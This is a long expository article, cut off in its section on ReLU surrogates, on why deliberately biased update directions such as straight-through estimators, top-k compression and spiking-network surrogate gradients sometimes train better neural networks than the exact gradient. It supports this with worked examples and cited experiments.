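# When following a deliberately wrong gradient trains a better model than following the true one

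## What makes a gradient wrong, and what would it mean for it to win?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. To train it, we choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and lower it in many small steps. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

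Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and computes wx. The loss is (wx − y)², and the only example has x = 2 and y = 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The derivative with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 1.16, where the loss is about 13.5. A real network chains many such functions together and computes its output layer by layer in the forward pass. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer, in the backward pass, to compute the derivative with respect to every parameter. The full set of examples is usually too large to process at each step, so training uses a small random sample called a minibatch. The minibatch gradient is noisy, but on average it equals the full gradient.

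A wrong gradient is an update direction that by design does not equal the true gradient, even on average. Many widely used methods follow one because they replace a derivative, drop a term, shorten the gradient vector or send the error back through random weights. Sometimes this trains a better network than following the true gradient would.

That sounds paradoxical only until we define "better". The stated loss is the function that training is set up to minimise. The real objective is what the trainer wants, such as accuracy on new photographs, the reward a program earns in a game, or the loss of the low-precision copy that will run on a phone. The true gradient is the exact derivative of the stated loss, so following it isn't guaranteed to improve the real objective.

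### Downhill without the gradient

Even for the stated loss, the negative gradient is only the steepest way down. Call the loss f and suppose it is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then for any direction g and any learning rate η,

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η ∇f(w)·g + ½Lη²‖g‖².

This is the descent inequality, on which *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) builds its theory of noisy training. Here ∇f(w) is the true gradient, and the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is proportional to η² and the middle term to η, so the middle term dominates when steps are small. If g has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the loss falls for every η below 2∇f·g / (L‖g‖²).

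In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) trained networks on guessed directions and concluded that a cosine of 0.02 with the true gradient, an angle of almost 89 degrees, is enough for high training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. But the errors in that test were random, and random errors cancel over many steps. Networks learned more slowly when the guesses had the same cosine but a systematic error.

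Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that if an update makes an acute angle ψ with the negative gradient, then it equals the negative gradient multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix, which stretches space by positive factors along perpendicular axes. The wrong direction is therefore the direction of steepest descent under a different measure of distance. The required distortion grows quickly with the angle. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is at least (1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ), which is about 14 at 60 degrees and 130 at 80. The result is weaker than the title suggests, because the matrix may change at every step, so we can infer little from it about where training ends.

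A wrong gradient also need not point within 90 degrees of the true one. A surrogate gradient keeps the forward pass but uses another function's derivative in the backward pass. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) differentiates a tiny network of steep S-shaped units as if the units were flatter. For one choice of weights, the surrogate derivative had the opposite sign to the true one. Two paths with opposing effects ran from the weight to the output. One was nearly saturated and contributed little to the true derivative, but under the flatter curve it outweighed the other.

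### Bias, variance and a small example

The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average and the quantity it estimates. Its variance is its average squared distance from its own average. Writing E for an average over the randomness, the mean squared error splits into these two parts, as Demidovich, Malinovsky and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, set out:

E‖g − ∇f‖² = ‖E[g] − ∇f‖² + E‖g − E[g]‖².

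Suppose the true gradient is (1, 1) and an unbiased estimate of it has noise variances of 0.1 and 9 in its two entries. The estimate's mean squared error is 9.1. Replacing the second entry with zero introduces a squared bias of 1 but removes the variance of 9, so the error drops to 1.1. The table also shows the average drop in the loss that the descent inequality guarantees for one step.

| | Unbiased estimate | Second entry dropped |
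|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0 | 1 |
| Variance | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Guaranteed drop at η = 0.1/L | 0.14/L | 0.09/L |
| Guaranteed drop at each estimate's best η | 0.18/L | 0.45/L |

The same trade-off appears when several machines train one network together, since they often save bandwidth by sending only part of the gradient. The top-k method sends the k largest entries, which makes it biased. Rand-k is unbiased because it sends k random entries, scaled up so that the result is correct on average. Demidovich and colleagues report that greedy choices such as top-k often perform better. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a biased gradient estimator that clearly outperforms an unbiased one because its variance is much lower. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) analyses momentum, a running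 average of past gradients used in most modern optimisers, as a biased estimator because the parameters have moved since the older gradients were computed.

But mean squared error understates the harm bias does when steps are small. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) gives a convergence bound in which the error per step is the squared bias plus ηL times the variance. This equals the mean squared error only when ηL = 1. With smaller steps, the noise cancels over time while the bias accumulates. In the example, dropping the second entry improves this bound only if ηL exceeds 1/9; the descent inequality, which is tighter here, puts the threshold at 1/5. Even if dropping the entry improves a single step, dropping it at every step would leave the second parameter untrained.

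### How much bias can descent survive?

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, gave a general answer for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch procedure described above. They assumed that the squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇f‖² + ζ², where m is less than 1. The first part shrinks with the gradient, and the second may stay constant.

If ζ is zero, training still reaches a point where the true gradient vanishes, but takes longer by a factor of 1/(1 − m), or the square of that when noise dominates. This case includes top-k, where keeping k of d entries gives m of at most (d − k)/d. Sending one entry in a hundred therefore slows training by at most a factor of 100 when there is no other noise.

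If ζ is not zero, progress can stall once the squared gradient is down to about ζ²/(1 − m), and no learning rate removes that floor. Training can also move away from the minimum indefinitely. Ajalloeian and Stich consider a loss that equals |x| outside a small central region, and an update that uses the true derivative minus 2. To the right of x = 1, the true derivative is 1, so the update uses −1 and every step moves x further from the minimum.

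Later work has mostly relaxed the conditions. Bottou and colleagues had required the inner product of the average update and the true gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇f‖². Demidovich and colleagues compared eight existing sets of assumptions and proved convergence under a ninth that is weaker than all of them. It lets the inner product fall short of that bound by a constant, which again leaves an error floor. For momentum methods, *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) allows biased gradients as long as the bias eventually goes to zero.

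All these theorems measure success by the stated loss, so they treat bias as harmful and can show at most that the harm is small. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) mentions that bias can also be measured by how far it shifts the minimiser. That shift is an improvement if the new minimiser serves the real objective better. Theory has also begun to address performance on new data. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) derives stability bounds for biased updates in problems where one set of parameters minimises what another maximises.

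### Directions that belong to no loss

Often, no loss exists whose gradient is the wrong direction. This can be shown using the Jacobian of F, where F is the set of update directions, one at each point, and its Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each component of F with respect to each parameter. If F is the gradient of a twice-differentiable function, the Jacobian is symmetric, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) also states the converse, that on a region without holes, F is a gradient if its Jacobian is symmetric. A field that is not the gradient of any function is called non-conservative, and an asymmetric Jacobian shows that a field is of this kind.

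The field F(x, y) = (x − y, x + y) is not the gradient of any loss, because its first component changes by −1 per unit of y and its second by +1 per unit of x, and in a gradient these two rates would be equal. Yet following −F in small steps leads to the origin in a spiral. The direction −F is always 45 degrees from the steepest descent direction of ½(x² + y²), so each small step lowers that loss. Because of the rotation, the spiral converges only for learning rates below 1, whereas plain gradient descent on ½(x² + y²) converges for any rate below 2.

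An equivalent test is to add up the field along a closed loop. If the field is the gradient of some function, the total is zero, because the function has the same value at the start and end of the loop. Gygax and Zenke ran this test numerically on surrogate gradients and got nonzero totals, so surrogate gradients are not the gradient of a hidden "surrogate loss". Any method that changes only the backward pass risks the same result, and *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics* (2024) notes this about its own modification.

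Rotation can even help training. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, trained small networks to imitate another network and reversed the sign of the update for one weight out of 1,010. Across ten random starts, the altered rule converged faster than gradient descent, and the difference was significant with 500 or more training samples. Their explanation is that gradient descent slows down near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not minimal, while the reversed weight gets the network out by temporarily raising the loss. The advantage lasted until about half the weights in the output layer had reversed signs. In linear networks, reversing signs in the hidden layer could instead make the weights change chaotically and ruin performance. These were two-layer networks trained on synthetic data, and I would not assume the speed-up holds for large models without a test.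 *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for learning in physical systems, the benefit of rotation depends on the curvature of the loss over one step and on where the rotation leads over many steps.

### Four ways to win

A wrong gradient can beat the true one for quite different reasons.

1. The true gradient is zero. A unit that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has a flat response almost everywhere, and gradient learning is impractical on a mostly flat function, as Bengio (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*, explains. Straight-through estimators, which treat the threshold as the identity in the backward pass, at least produce a signal.
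2. The true gradient is informative but too noisy to estimate well, as in the example with variances of 0.1 and 9. Gradient clipping, which shortens very long gradients, can also trade bias for stability.
3. The true gradient lowers the training loss but leads to a worse solution. Many parameter settings fit the same examples, and they differ on new ones.
4. The stated loss is itself a poor proxy for the real objective. More data would not help here, because the function measures the wrong thing.

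A zero or noisy gradient is a practical problem, and a smoother network or a larger minibatch might restore the exact derivative's advantage. The other two cases are more fundamental because a more accurate gradient would not fix them and could make them worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

To credit a win to the direction of the updates, an experimenter has to keep the forward computation the same and change only the backward rule. *Same Loss, Different Gradients* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image classifier whose loss involves Bessel functions, which are awkward to compute. The published code used a hand-written derivative that, because of an approximation, unintentionally did not match the forward pass. From the same starting state, this version and an exactly differentiated one gave bit-for-bit identical losses but different gradients, and their parameters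 drifted apart over 1,000 updates. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the exact derivative reached 84.7% accuracy and the mismatched one 83.8%. On a similar version of the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the mismatched derivative led by 53.3% to 52.9%. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the CIFAR-100 gap is too small to show which derivative is better, and such comparisons need several random seeds.

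Each method also needs its own tuned learning rate. In the table above, the unbiased estimate wins at a shared rate of 0.1/L but loses when each method uses its own best rate. When Singhal and colleagues measured progress over a single step, they searched five step sizes for every method, including backpropagation. Other optimiser settings matter too. Their biased guess fell behind an unbiased one of equal cosine when they used momentum, but kept pace without it.

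Finally, the score has to come from the real objective. One of Singhal and colleagues' biased methods exceeded 95% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 without backpropagation, but got only 33% on new images.

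## How do networks learn when the true gradient is zero?

Phones and other small devices often run networks whose weights can take only a few values. A weight stored in two or four bits needs far less memory than one stored in 16 or 32, and arithmetic on it takes less computation. Quantisation converts a network to this form by replacing each weight w with Q(w), the nearest value on a coarse grid.

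The graph of Q against w is a staircase. If the grid consists of the integers, 1.2 and 1.201 both round to 1, so nudging the weight from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of Q is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, where Q jumps. Threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, have the same problem. The chain rule multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss back to each weight, so a single zero factor makes the product zero, and gradient descent never moves the weight.

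### The straight-through estimator, step by step

The straight-through estimator (STE) treats the rounding as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, in the backward pass only. It keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, the latent weights w, and repeats four steps:

1. Round the latent weights to get Q(w).
2. Run the forward pass with the rounded weights and compute the loss f.
3. Run the backward pass to get ∇f(Q(w)), the gradient with respect to the rounded weights.
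4. Subtract η∇f(Q(w)) from the latent weights.

After training, only the rounded weights go onto the device. Step 3 computes the exact gradient at the rounded weights, but the update is wrong because step 4 applies that gradient to the latent weights, which have different values.

The latent copy is necessary because a single update is usually much smaller than the gaps in the grid. If we subtracted 0.01 from a rounded weight of 1 and rounded again, we would be back at 1. A latent weight that starts at 1 accumulates these updates, and after fifty of them it reaches 0.5, the boundary between rounding to 1 and rounding to 0.

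Suppose a network has a single weight w, Q rounds it to the nearest integer (with 0.5 going to 0), and the loss is ½(Q(w) − 0.4)². The best integer is 0, with a loss of 0.08, while 1 has a loss of 0.18. Exact gradient descent starting from w = 1.2 never moves. The STE uses Q(w) − 0.4 as its gradient, and with a learning rate of 0.5 it takes the following steps.

| Latent weight w | Q(w) | Gradient used | Next w |
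|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

From then on, the latent weight cycles through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. Q(w) equals 1 in two of every five steps, so its average matches the target of 0.4, but it never settles on 0. The average loss over the cycle is 0.12, which is lower than if Q(w) stayed at 1 but higher than if it stayed at 0.

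A smaller learning rate η narrows the cycle around 0.5 but doesn't change the proportion of steps Q(w) spends at each integer. Each step changes w by −η(Q(w) − 0.4), and w stays within a bounded range, so over a long run these changes must nearly cancel, which requires Q(w) to average 0.4. If we stopped training at a random moment, we would end up with the wrong integer two times in five.

### From the perceptron to Hinton's lecture

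The idea is much older than its name. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's 1950s learning rule for a single layer of threshold units. The perceptron's update is what the chain rule would give if the threshold had a derivative of 1. Geoffrey Hinton proposed the same trick for deeper networks in lecture 15b of an online course in 2012. Bengio described it in May 2013, and that August Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it "straight-through" in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They wrote that the estimator is clearly biased. It has the right sign with one layer of threshold units, they found, but this is not guaranteed when the signal passes back through more layers.

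### Noise turns a step into a slope

Hinton's trick began as a heuristic, but there is a way to derive it. Suppose a unit receives an input u and outputs h = 1 if u + ξ > 0, and 0 otherwise, where ξ is random noise with a density p that is symmetric around zero. The output is still 0 or 1 on every run, but its average is the probability that ξ exceeds −u:

E[h] = ∫ p(ξ) dξ from −u to ∞, so dE[h]/du = p(−u) = p(u).

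The expected output is a smooth function of the input, and its slope is the noise density. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, the expected output is a sigmoid, with a slope of 0.25 at the threshold and less than 0.01 at u = 5. Uniform noise between −½ and ½ gives a slope of 1 inside that band and 0 outside it. If we add the same uniform noise to w before rounding it to an integer, the average rounded value is exactly w, so the slope is 1 everywhere, as the STE assumes.

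*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) generalizes this into an interpretation of surrogate gradients. If the surrogate curve is the cumulative distribution of some noise, the surrogate gradient approximates the true gradient of a network with that noise, even if the designer chose the curve by trial and error.

The approximation can still be poor, because the derivative of the expected output is not the derivative of the expected loss. In the integer example with noisy rounding and w between 0 and 1, Q equals 1 with probability w. The expected loss is 0.18w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.08 + 0.1w, and its derivative is 0.1 for every w. Following that derivative lowers w until Q settles on 0, the best integer. The average STE update uses w − 0.4 instead, which has the wrong sign whenever w is below 0.4. The true derivative is the difference between the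 loss at 1 and the loss at 0, but the STE replaces this difference with the slope of the loss at whichever value Q takes, either 0.6 or −0.4. The two would agree if the loss were linear in the output, but here it is quadratic.

Noisy units also have an unbiased gradient estimator. Bengio and colleagues multiply the loss by the difference between a unit's sampled output and its probability of outputting 1, and prove that this product averages to the true gradient. Computing it requires no backward pass through the unit. But the estimate is very noisy because it scales with the whole loss, including the part the unit doesn't affect.

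They compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network in which 2,000 gating units switch other units on and off, with about 10% on at a time. The test error was 1.39% with the STE, 1.89% with the unbiased estimator, and 1.60% with ordinary noise-free gates trained by backpropagation. The unbiased estimator also needed a learning rate for the gates 100 times smaller than for the rest of the network. The STE did better when its backward pass left out the slope of the sigmoid, although the slope belongs there according to the derivation above.

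*MuProp* (2015) describes a less noisy unbiased estimator, which includes a term backpropagated through the units' average activations and significantly outperformed the STE on certain tasks. So the STE probably won on MNIST because the competing estimator was noisy enough for the STE's lower variance to outweigh its bias.

### Which surrogates lead downhill?

Most quantised networks contain no noise, and the data smooths the loss instead. For a single example, the loss of a network with threshold units is flat almost everywhere. But across a large population of inputs, a slight change in a weight moves a few of them across the threshold, so the average loss changes gradually and can have a nonzero gradient. Backpropagation cannot find that gradient because it averages the derivatives of individual examples, which are all zero.

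Yin and colleagues asked whether surrogates point in a similar direction. They studied a small network with two trainable layers and threshold units, whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and whose labels come from another network of the same form. They compared three surrogate derivatives:

- the identity, with a derivative of 1 everywhere;
- the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), with a derivative of 1 for positive inputs only;
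- the clipped ReLU, with a derivative of 1 only between 0 and 1.

With either ReLU surrogate, the expected update has a non-negative inner product with the population gradient. If the learning rate is small enough, the loss falls at every step, and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point.

The identity fails this test even though its inner product with the true gradient is also non-negative, and is twice that of the plain ReLU surrogate. Near one kind of local minimum, the gradient with respect to the output weights shrinks to zero. The identity update for the hidden weights becomes almost perpendicular to their true gradient but does not shrink to zero. In the descent inequality, the term that lowers the loss then vanishes while the term proportional to ‖g‖² remains, so the loss rises for any fixed learning rate. The update must therefore vanish at the minimum, as both ReLU updates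 do, as well as have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient.

The minimum in that proof is a bad one, with the hidden weights pointing in exactly the wrong direction, so leaving it would do no harm. The evidence of damage comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, in which Yin and colleagues quantised the units' outputs, kept the weights at full precision, and started every run from a trained full-precision network. The table gives validation accuracy in percent for two common image networks.

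| Network and bits per output | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 2 bits | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| VGG-11, 4 bits | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The forward pass is the same across each row, so the differences within a row come from the backward pass. A quantised output stops rising once its input passes the highest level. The clipped ReLU has a derivative of zero there, while the other two surrogates still pass a gradient through units whose output no longer changes.

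To test whether the identity was driving training away from good solutions, they took 4-bit ResNet-20 networks trained with the two ReLU surrogates and continued training them with the identity at a tiny learning rate of 0.00001. The training loss and validation error both rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After 200 more epochs at normal learning rates, the networks had settled at much worse minima.

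Width smooths a network in much the same way as data does. Take N threshold units and let f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σ vⱼH(wⱼ·x), where H is the step function, the hidden weights wⱼ are random, and each output weight vⱼ is 1 or −1. Suppose we update the hidden weights on an example x′ using a surrogate derivative s. The output for another input x changes only through units for which wⱼ·x lies so close to zero that the update flips them. A very wide network always has some of these, and together they give

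change in f(x) ≈ −η K(x, x′) ℓ′(x′), where K(x, x′) = (x·x′) p(0) E[s(w·x′) | w·x = 0].

Here ℓ′(x′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for x′, and p is the density of w·x. The function K is the surrogate-gradient tangent kernel, the counterpart of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a true gradient step on one example changes a wide network's output for another. When x and x′ are the same, K equals ‖x‖²p(0)s(0). This is positive if s(0) is, so a step on an example moves its own output in the direction that lowers its loss, even though every unit has a derivative of zero. Replacing s with the threshold's true derivative, an infinitely tall spike at zero, would make this value infinite. Using s keeps K finite but loses the symmetry of the neural tangent kernel, so K generally changes when x and x′ trade places if the two inputs differ in length.

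*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) derives bounds on performance on new data, which the results above do not address. It studies the identity STE in a network of threshold units with fixed output weights and hidden weights that start at zero. Throughout training, every hidden weight vector remains a multiple of one shared vector. The network therefore classifies like a single linear unit, however many units it has, and the STE reduces to the perceptron rule. This is why the identity STE works here but not in the network that Yin and colleagues studied, where both layers learn.

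Suppose a linear classifier separates the two classes with margin γ, and no input is longer than R. If we train for one pass over n examples and pick one of the intermediate classifiers at random, its expected error is at most R²/(γ²n). With R/γ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1%. In high dimensions, no learning method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ying also proves a bound that shrinks as 1/√n without assuming that the classes are separable, but it applies to a substitute loss, max(0, −y u·x) for a label y of 1 or −1. That loss is zero at u = 0, where training begins, so a low loss does not imply good accuracy. Both bounds rely on the collapse to a linear classifier, so they do not explain why deep quantised networks generalise.

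### Training the network that will be deployed

The simplest way to get a low-precision network is post-training quantisation, which means training at full precision and rounding at the end. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding in the training loop, usually with the STE. It takes more compute but can produce a better network, as a small example shows.

Let five weights each round to the nearest integer, with 0.5 rounding down, and let the loss be ½(S − 2)², where S is their sum. Full-precision training might stop at 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 2 and give a loss of zero. All five round to 0, so the deployed network has a loss of 2. More full-precision training changes nothing, because the gradient at the unrounded weights is zero. The straight-through estimator (STE) takes the gradient at the rounded weights, which is −2 for each weight. With a learning rate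 of 0.05, every unrounded weight rises by 0.1. The last two now round to 1, so the rounded sum is 2 and training stops. The unrounded loss has risen from 0 to 0.125, while the deployed loss has fallen from 2 to 0.

Li, Ma and Cui (2026) propose a geometric account of this effect in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*. They picture the loss around a trained network as a river in a valley. Full-precision training moves along the river, which has a nearly flat basin on either side, bounded by steep walls. Rounding may move the weights out of the basin and onto a wall. Methods that choose the rounding by measuring the curvature at the trained weights can miss this danger, because the basin is flat and the wall begins further out. The STE computes its gradient on the wall, where the loss falls steeply towards the basin, so it shifts the latent weights until their rounded copy is back in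 the basin.

They prove that this return takes a finite number of steps, under conditions on the landscape and the grid. If the basin is equally wide in all directions and the river is straight, the basin's radius must exceed 2ρG/c, where ρ is the largest distance that rounding can move the weights, G is the largest gradient length and c is the weakest inward slope of the wall. G is at least as large as c, so the radius must be more than 2ρ, and rounding from the inner half of the basin can never leave it. The theorem therefore applies only to networks that full-precision training has left in the outer half. If the grid is too coarse to meet the radius condition, the theorem guarantees nothing, although training may still succeed.

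The experiments test whether the STE helps beyond the extra training it involves, which matters more in practice. For two image networks on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues took the full-precision network after 180 epochs and trained it for 20 more, either with the STE or at full precision followed by AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down. Both options used the same type of grid. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five random seeds.

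| Network and bits per weight | STE training | Full-precision training, then AdaRound |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 87.92 | 84.51 |
| ResNet-20, 3 bits | 91.19 | 91.08 |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 91.75 | 91.87 |
| ResNet-56, 2 bits | 90.50 | 89.07 |
| ResNet-56, 3 bits | 92.80 | 93.04 |
| ResNet-56, 4 bits | 93.42 | 93.46 |

At two bits, the STE is ahead by 3.4 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations below 0.9. At three and four bits the two methods are about level, and training with the true gradient and then rounding carefully is slightly ahead in three of the four comparisons. This fits the basin account, in which rounding to a fine grid rarely moves the weights onto a wall of the basin. It also limits the claim that the wrong gradient is better, because on these networks its advantage disappears once the rounded loss resembles the unrounded one.

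The bit width at which STE training loses its advantage depends on the network. Li and colleagues tested DeiT-Tiny, an image transformer with 5 million parameters, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At three bits, STE training reached 66.60% accuracy. Full-precision fine-tuning followed by GPTQ, a rounding method that uses curvature, reached 56.73%, though with only one seed.

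Li and colleagues also trained a language model with 213 million parameters, again in a single run, and rounded its weights to four bits. From the trained weights, the STE and GPTQ moved in directions about 92 degrees apart, and the STE moved a much shorter distance. They conclude that the STE does not merely adjust what GPTQ does. That is fair, but almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so the angle is not evidence for basins in particular. The loss profiles are more informative. The loss climbed steadily towards the GPTQ solution, but it first dipped below its starting value towards the STE solution.

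### Spiking networks and the slope of the surrogate

Spiking networks imitate the brief electrical pulses that brain cells use to communicate. Each unit adds its inputs to a stored value, the membrane potential, which leaks away over time. When the potential crosses a threshold, the unit emits a spike and resets. Spikes are all or nothing, so training needs a surrogate derivative, and the designer has to choose how steep to make its curve.

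For units that fire at random, the noise derivation suggests matching the slope of the surrogate to the noise. Gygax and Zenke extended this rule to networks with several layers, where the exact derivative of the expected output is impractical to compute because each layer's input depends on which units fired in the layer before. They instead fix the spikes from one random forward pass and smooth each layer separately, given the spikes that reached it. This gives the usual surrogate gradient with the matched slope. It has little variance and works with backpropagation, though it is biased.

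The rule fails for networks without noise, which are the usual case, because the matching slope would be infinite, and very steep surrogates train unstably and perform poorly. Practitioners therefore use a much flatter curve, as if the units were noisy. The flattening can reverse the sign of a derivative, as it did in the tiny network described earlier. The forward pass there used S-curves with a steepness of 100, and the surrogate used a steepness of 25. Apart from a common positive factor, the two opposing paths contributed 0.0035 and −0.0007 to the true derivative, making it positive. They contributed 0.0114 and −0.0173 to the surrogate derivative, making it negative.

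A shallow surrogate has the practical advantage of preserving more of the gradient in deep networks. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues, 2025) uses the derivative 1/(1 + k|x|)², where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold and k sets the steepness. At a distance of 0.1, this equals 0.83 for k = 1 and 0.008 for k = 100. Over four such units in a row, these derivatives alone reduce the gradient to almost half its size with the shallow slope and to about five billionths with the steep one.

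The drawback of a shallow slope is that it changes the gradient's direction. In the deeper layers of a four-layer network, the cosine between the shallow and the steep surrogate gradient fell to about zero. Van den Berghe and colleagues treat the steep surrogate as a stand-in for the true gradient and conclude that shallow slopes make the deeper updates essentially random. But the true gradient is zero here, so the comparison shows only that the two surrogates disagree, not which one is more useful.

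They then trained a spiking network to control a small drone. When the network learned by imitating recorded commands, the slope made hardly any difference. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its own actions earn, shallow slopes or slopes that steepened during training improved performance by a factor of 2.1. Networks trained with steepening slopes also reached a reward of 100 in 4.5 times fewer epochs than those trained with a fixed slope of 100.

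Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, since imprecise updates make the drone try more varied behaviour. This is plausible and would explain why imitation did not benefit. However, a shallow slope also makes the updates larger in the deeper layers. To separate the two explanations, one could train with a steep surrogate and either match its updates in size to those of the shallow one or add random noise. Their best controller earned more than 400 points while other training methods stayed below −200, but the slope explains little of this difference because all the methods used the same adaptive slope. A second, non-spiking controller that flew the drone at the start of each attempt mattered most. Without it, the reward dropped from 412 to 32.

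### What the bias costs at very low precision

Most comparisons that favor the STE are against a gradient of zero or training that ignores rounding, and neither kind shows that the STE's bias is harmless. At two bits per weight, the DeiT-Tiny network trained by Li and colleagues reached 52.78% accuracy, against 72.14% at full precision. Some of that gap is unavoidable because two-bit weights can represent fewer functions, so the gap does not measure the bias.

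Yin and colleagues' experiments with a two-bit ResNet-20 are better evidence, since only the backward pass varied. Accuracy ranged from 46.52% with the identity to 88.39% with the clipped ReLU. The training loss was 1.56 with the identity and 0.24 with the clipped ReLU, so the identity version failed to fit even its training examples. The clipped version still uses a wrong gradient, and the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a better update would add.

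Theory suggests that the endless flipping in the one-weight example also occurs in large models. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyses a linear model with quantised weights and inputs and a very large number of dimensions. In one simulation with 3,000 weights, every true weight was 1, but the quantised weights could only be −2, 0 or 2. The latent weights gathered around 1, the threshold between 0 and 2, where even a tiny update can flip the rounded value.

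Ichikawa and colleagues show that the error on new data typically stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops sharply. The length of the plateau depends on the range that the grid covers. With very few bits, the error can also rise and fall, which slows convergence. Quantising the inputs as well can degrade performance significantly. In some regimes, however, rounding keeps training stable at learning rates that would be too high for the unquantised model.

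Attempts to correct the STE often try to make the latent weights settle on the grid. Ying recounts that Bai, Wang and Liberty gave a convex example in which BinaryConnect, an STE method for weights of 1 and −1, fails to converge. Their replacement, ProxQuant, computes the gradient at the latent weights themselves and adds a penalty that pulls each weight towards its nearest grid value. In the one-weight example, the gradient would first bring w to 0.4, and the penalty, as it gradually strengthened, would then pull w to 0, the best integer.

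The drawback is that early in training the gradient is computed for a network with unrounded weights, a mismatch that the STE avoids. PARQ, a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues, also uses a penalty to draw the weights towards discrete values, and Li and colleagues report that the STE is a limiting case of it. A designer can therefore choose how abruptly to impose the discrete values. A gentle penalty keeps the gradient more accurate for most of training, while abrupt rounding exposes the deployed network's errors from the first step.

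## Can a wrong gradient win when the true one is available and informative?

Quantised and spiking networks need a wrong gradient because their true gradient is zero. ReLU networks do not need one, since backpropagation with the exact ReLU derivative has worked well for more than a decade. If a different derivative trains a better ReLU network, the reason cannot be that the true gradient was unusable.

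### A smooth derivative behind a ReLU

ReLUs do have one weakness. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs 0, its derivative is always 0, and its incoming weights stop changing. Horuz, Kasenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurrection of the ReLU*, set out to revive such dead units with a method called SUGAR. It keeps the ReLU in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. The function that worked best, which they found by trial and error, is

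B-SiLU(x) = (x + 1.67)σ(x) − 0.835, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Its derivative is s(x) = σ(x) + (x + 1.67)σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). At x = −1 this equals 0.40, so a unit that outputs 0 still receives a gradient. At x = 1 it equals 1.26, a little more than the ReLU's slope of 1. The derivative is slightly negative for x below about −2.7.

The swap takes two lines of code and relies on the stop-gradient operator, written sg. Software passes the argument of sg through unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. SUGAR computes

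m = x · sg(s(x)), then y = m − sg(m) + sg(ReLU(x)).

The two copies of m cancel in the forward pass, leaving y = ReLU(x). In the backward pass, only the first m has a derivative, which is s(x).

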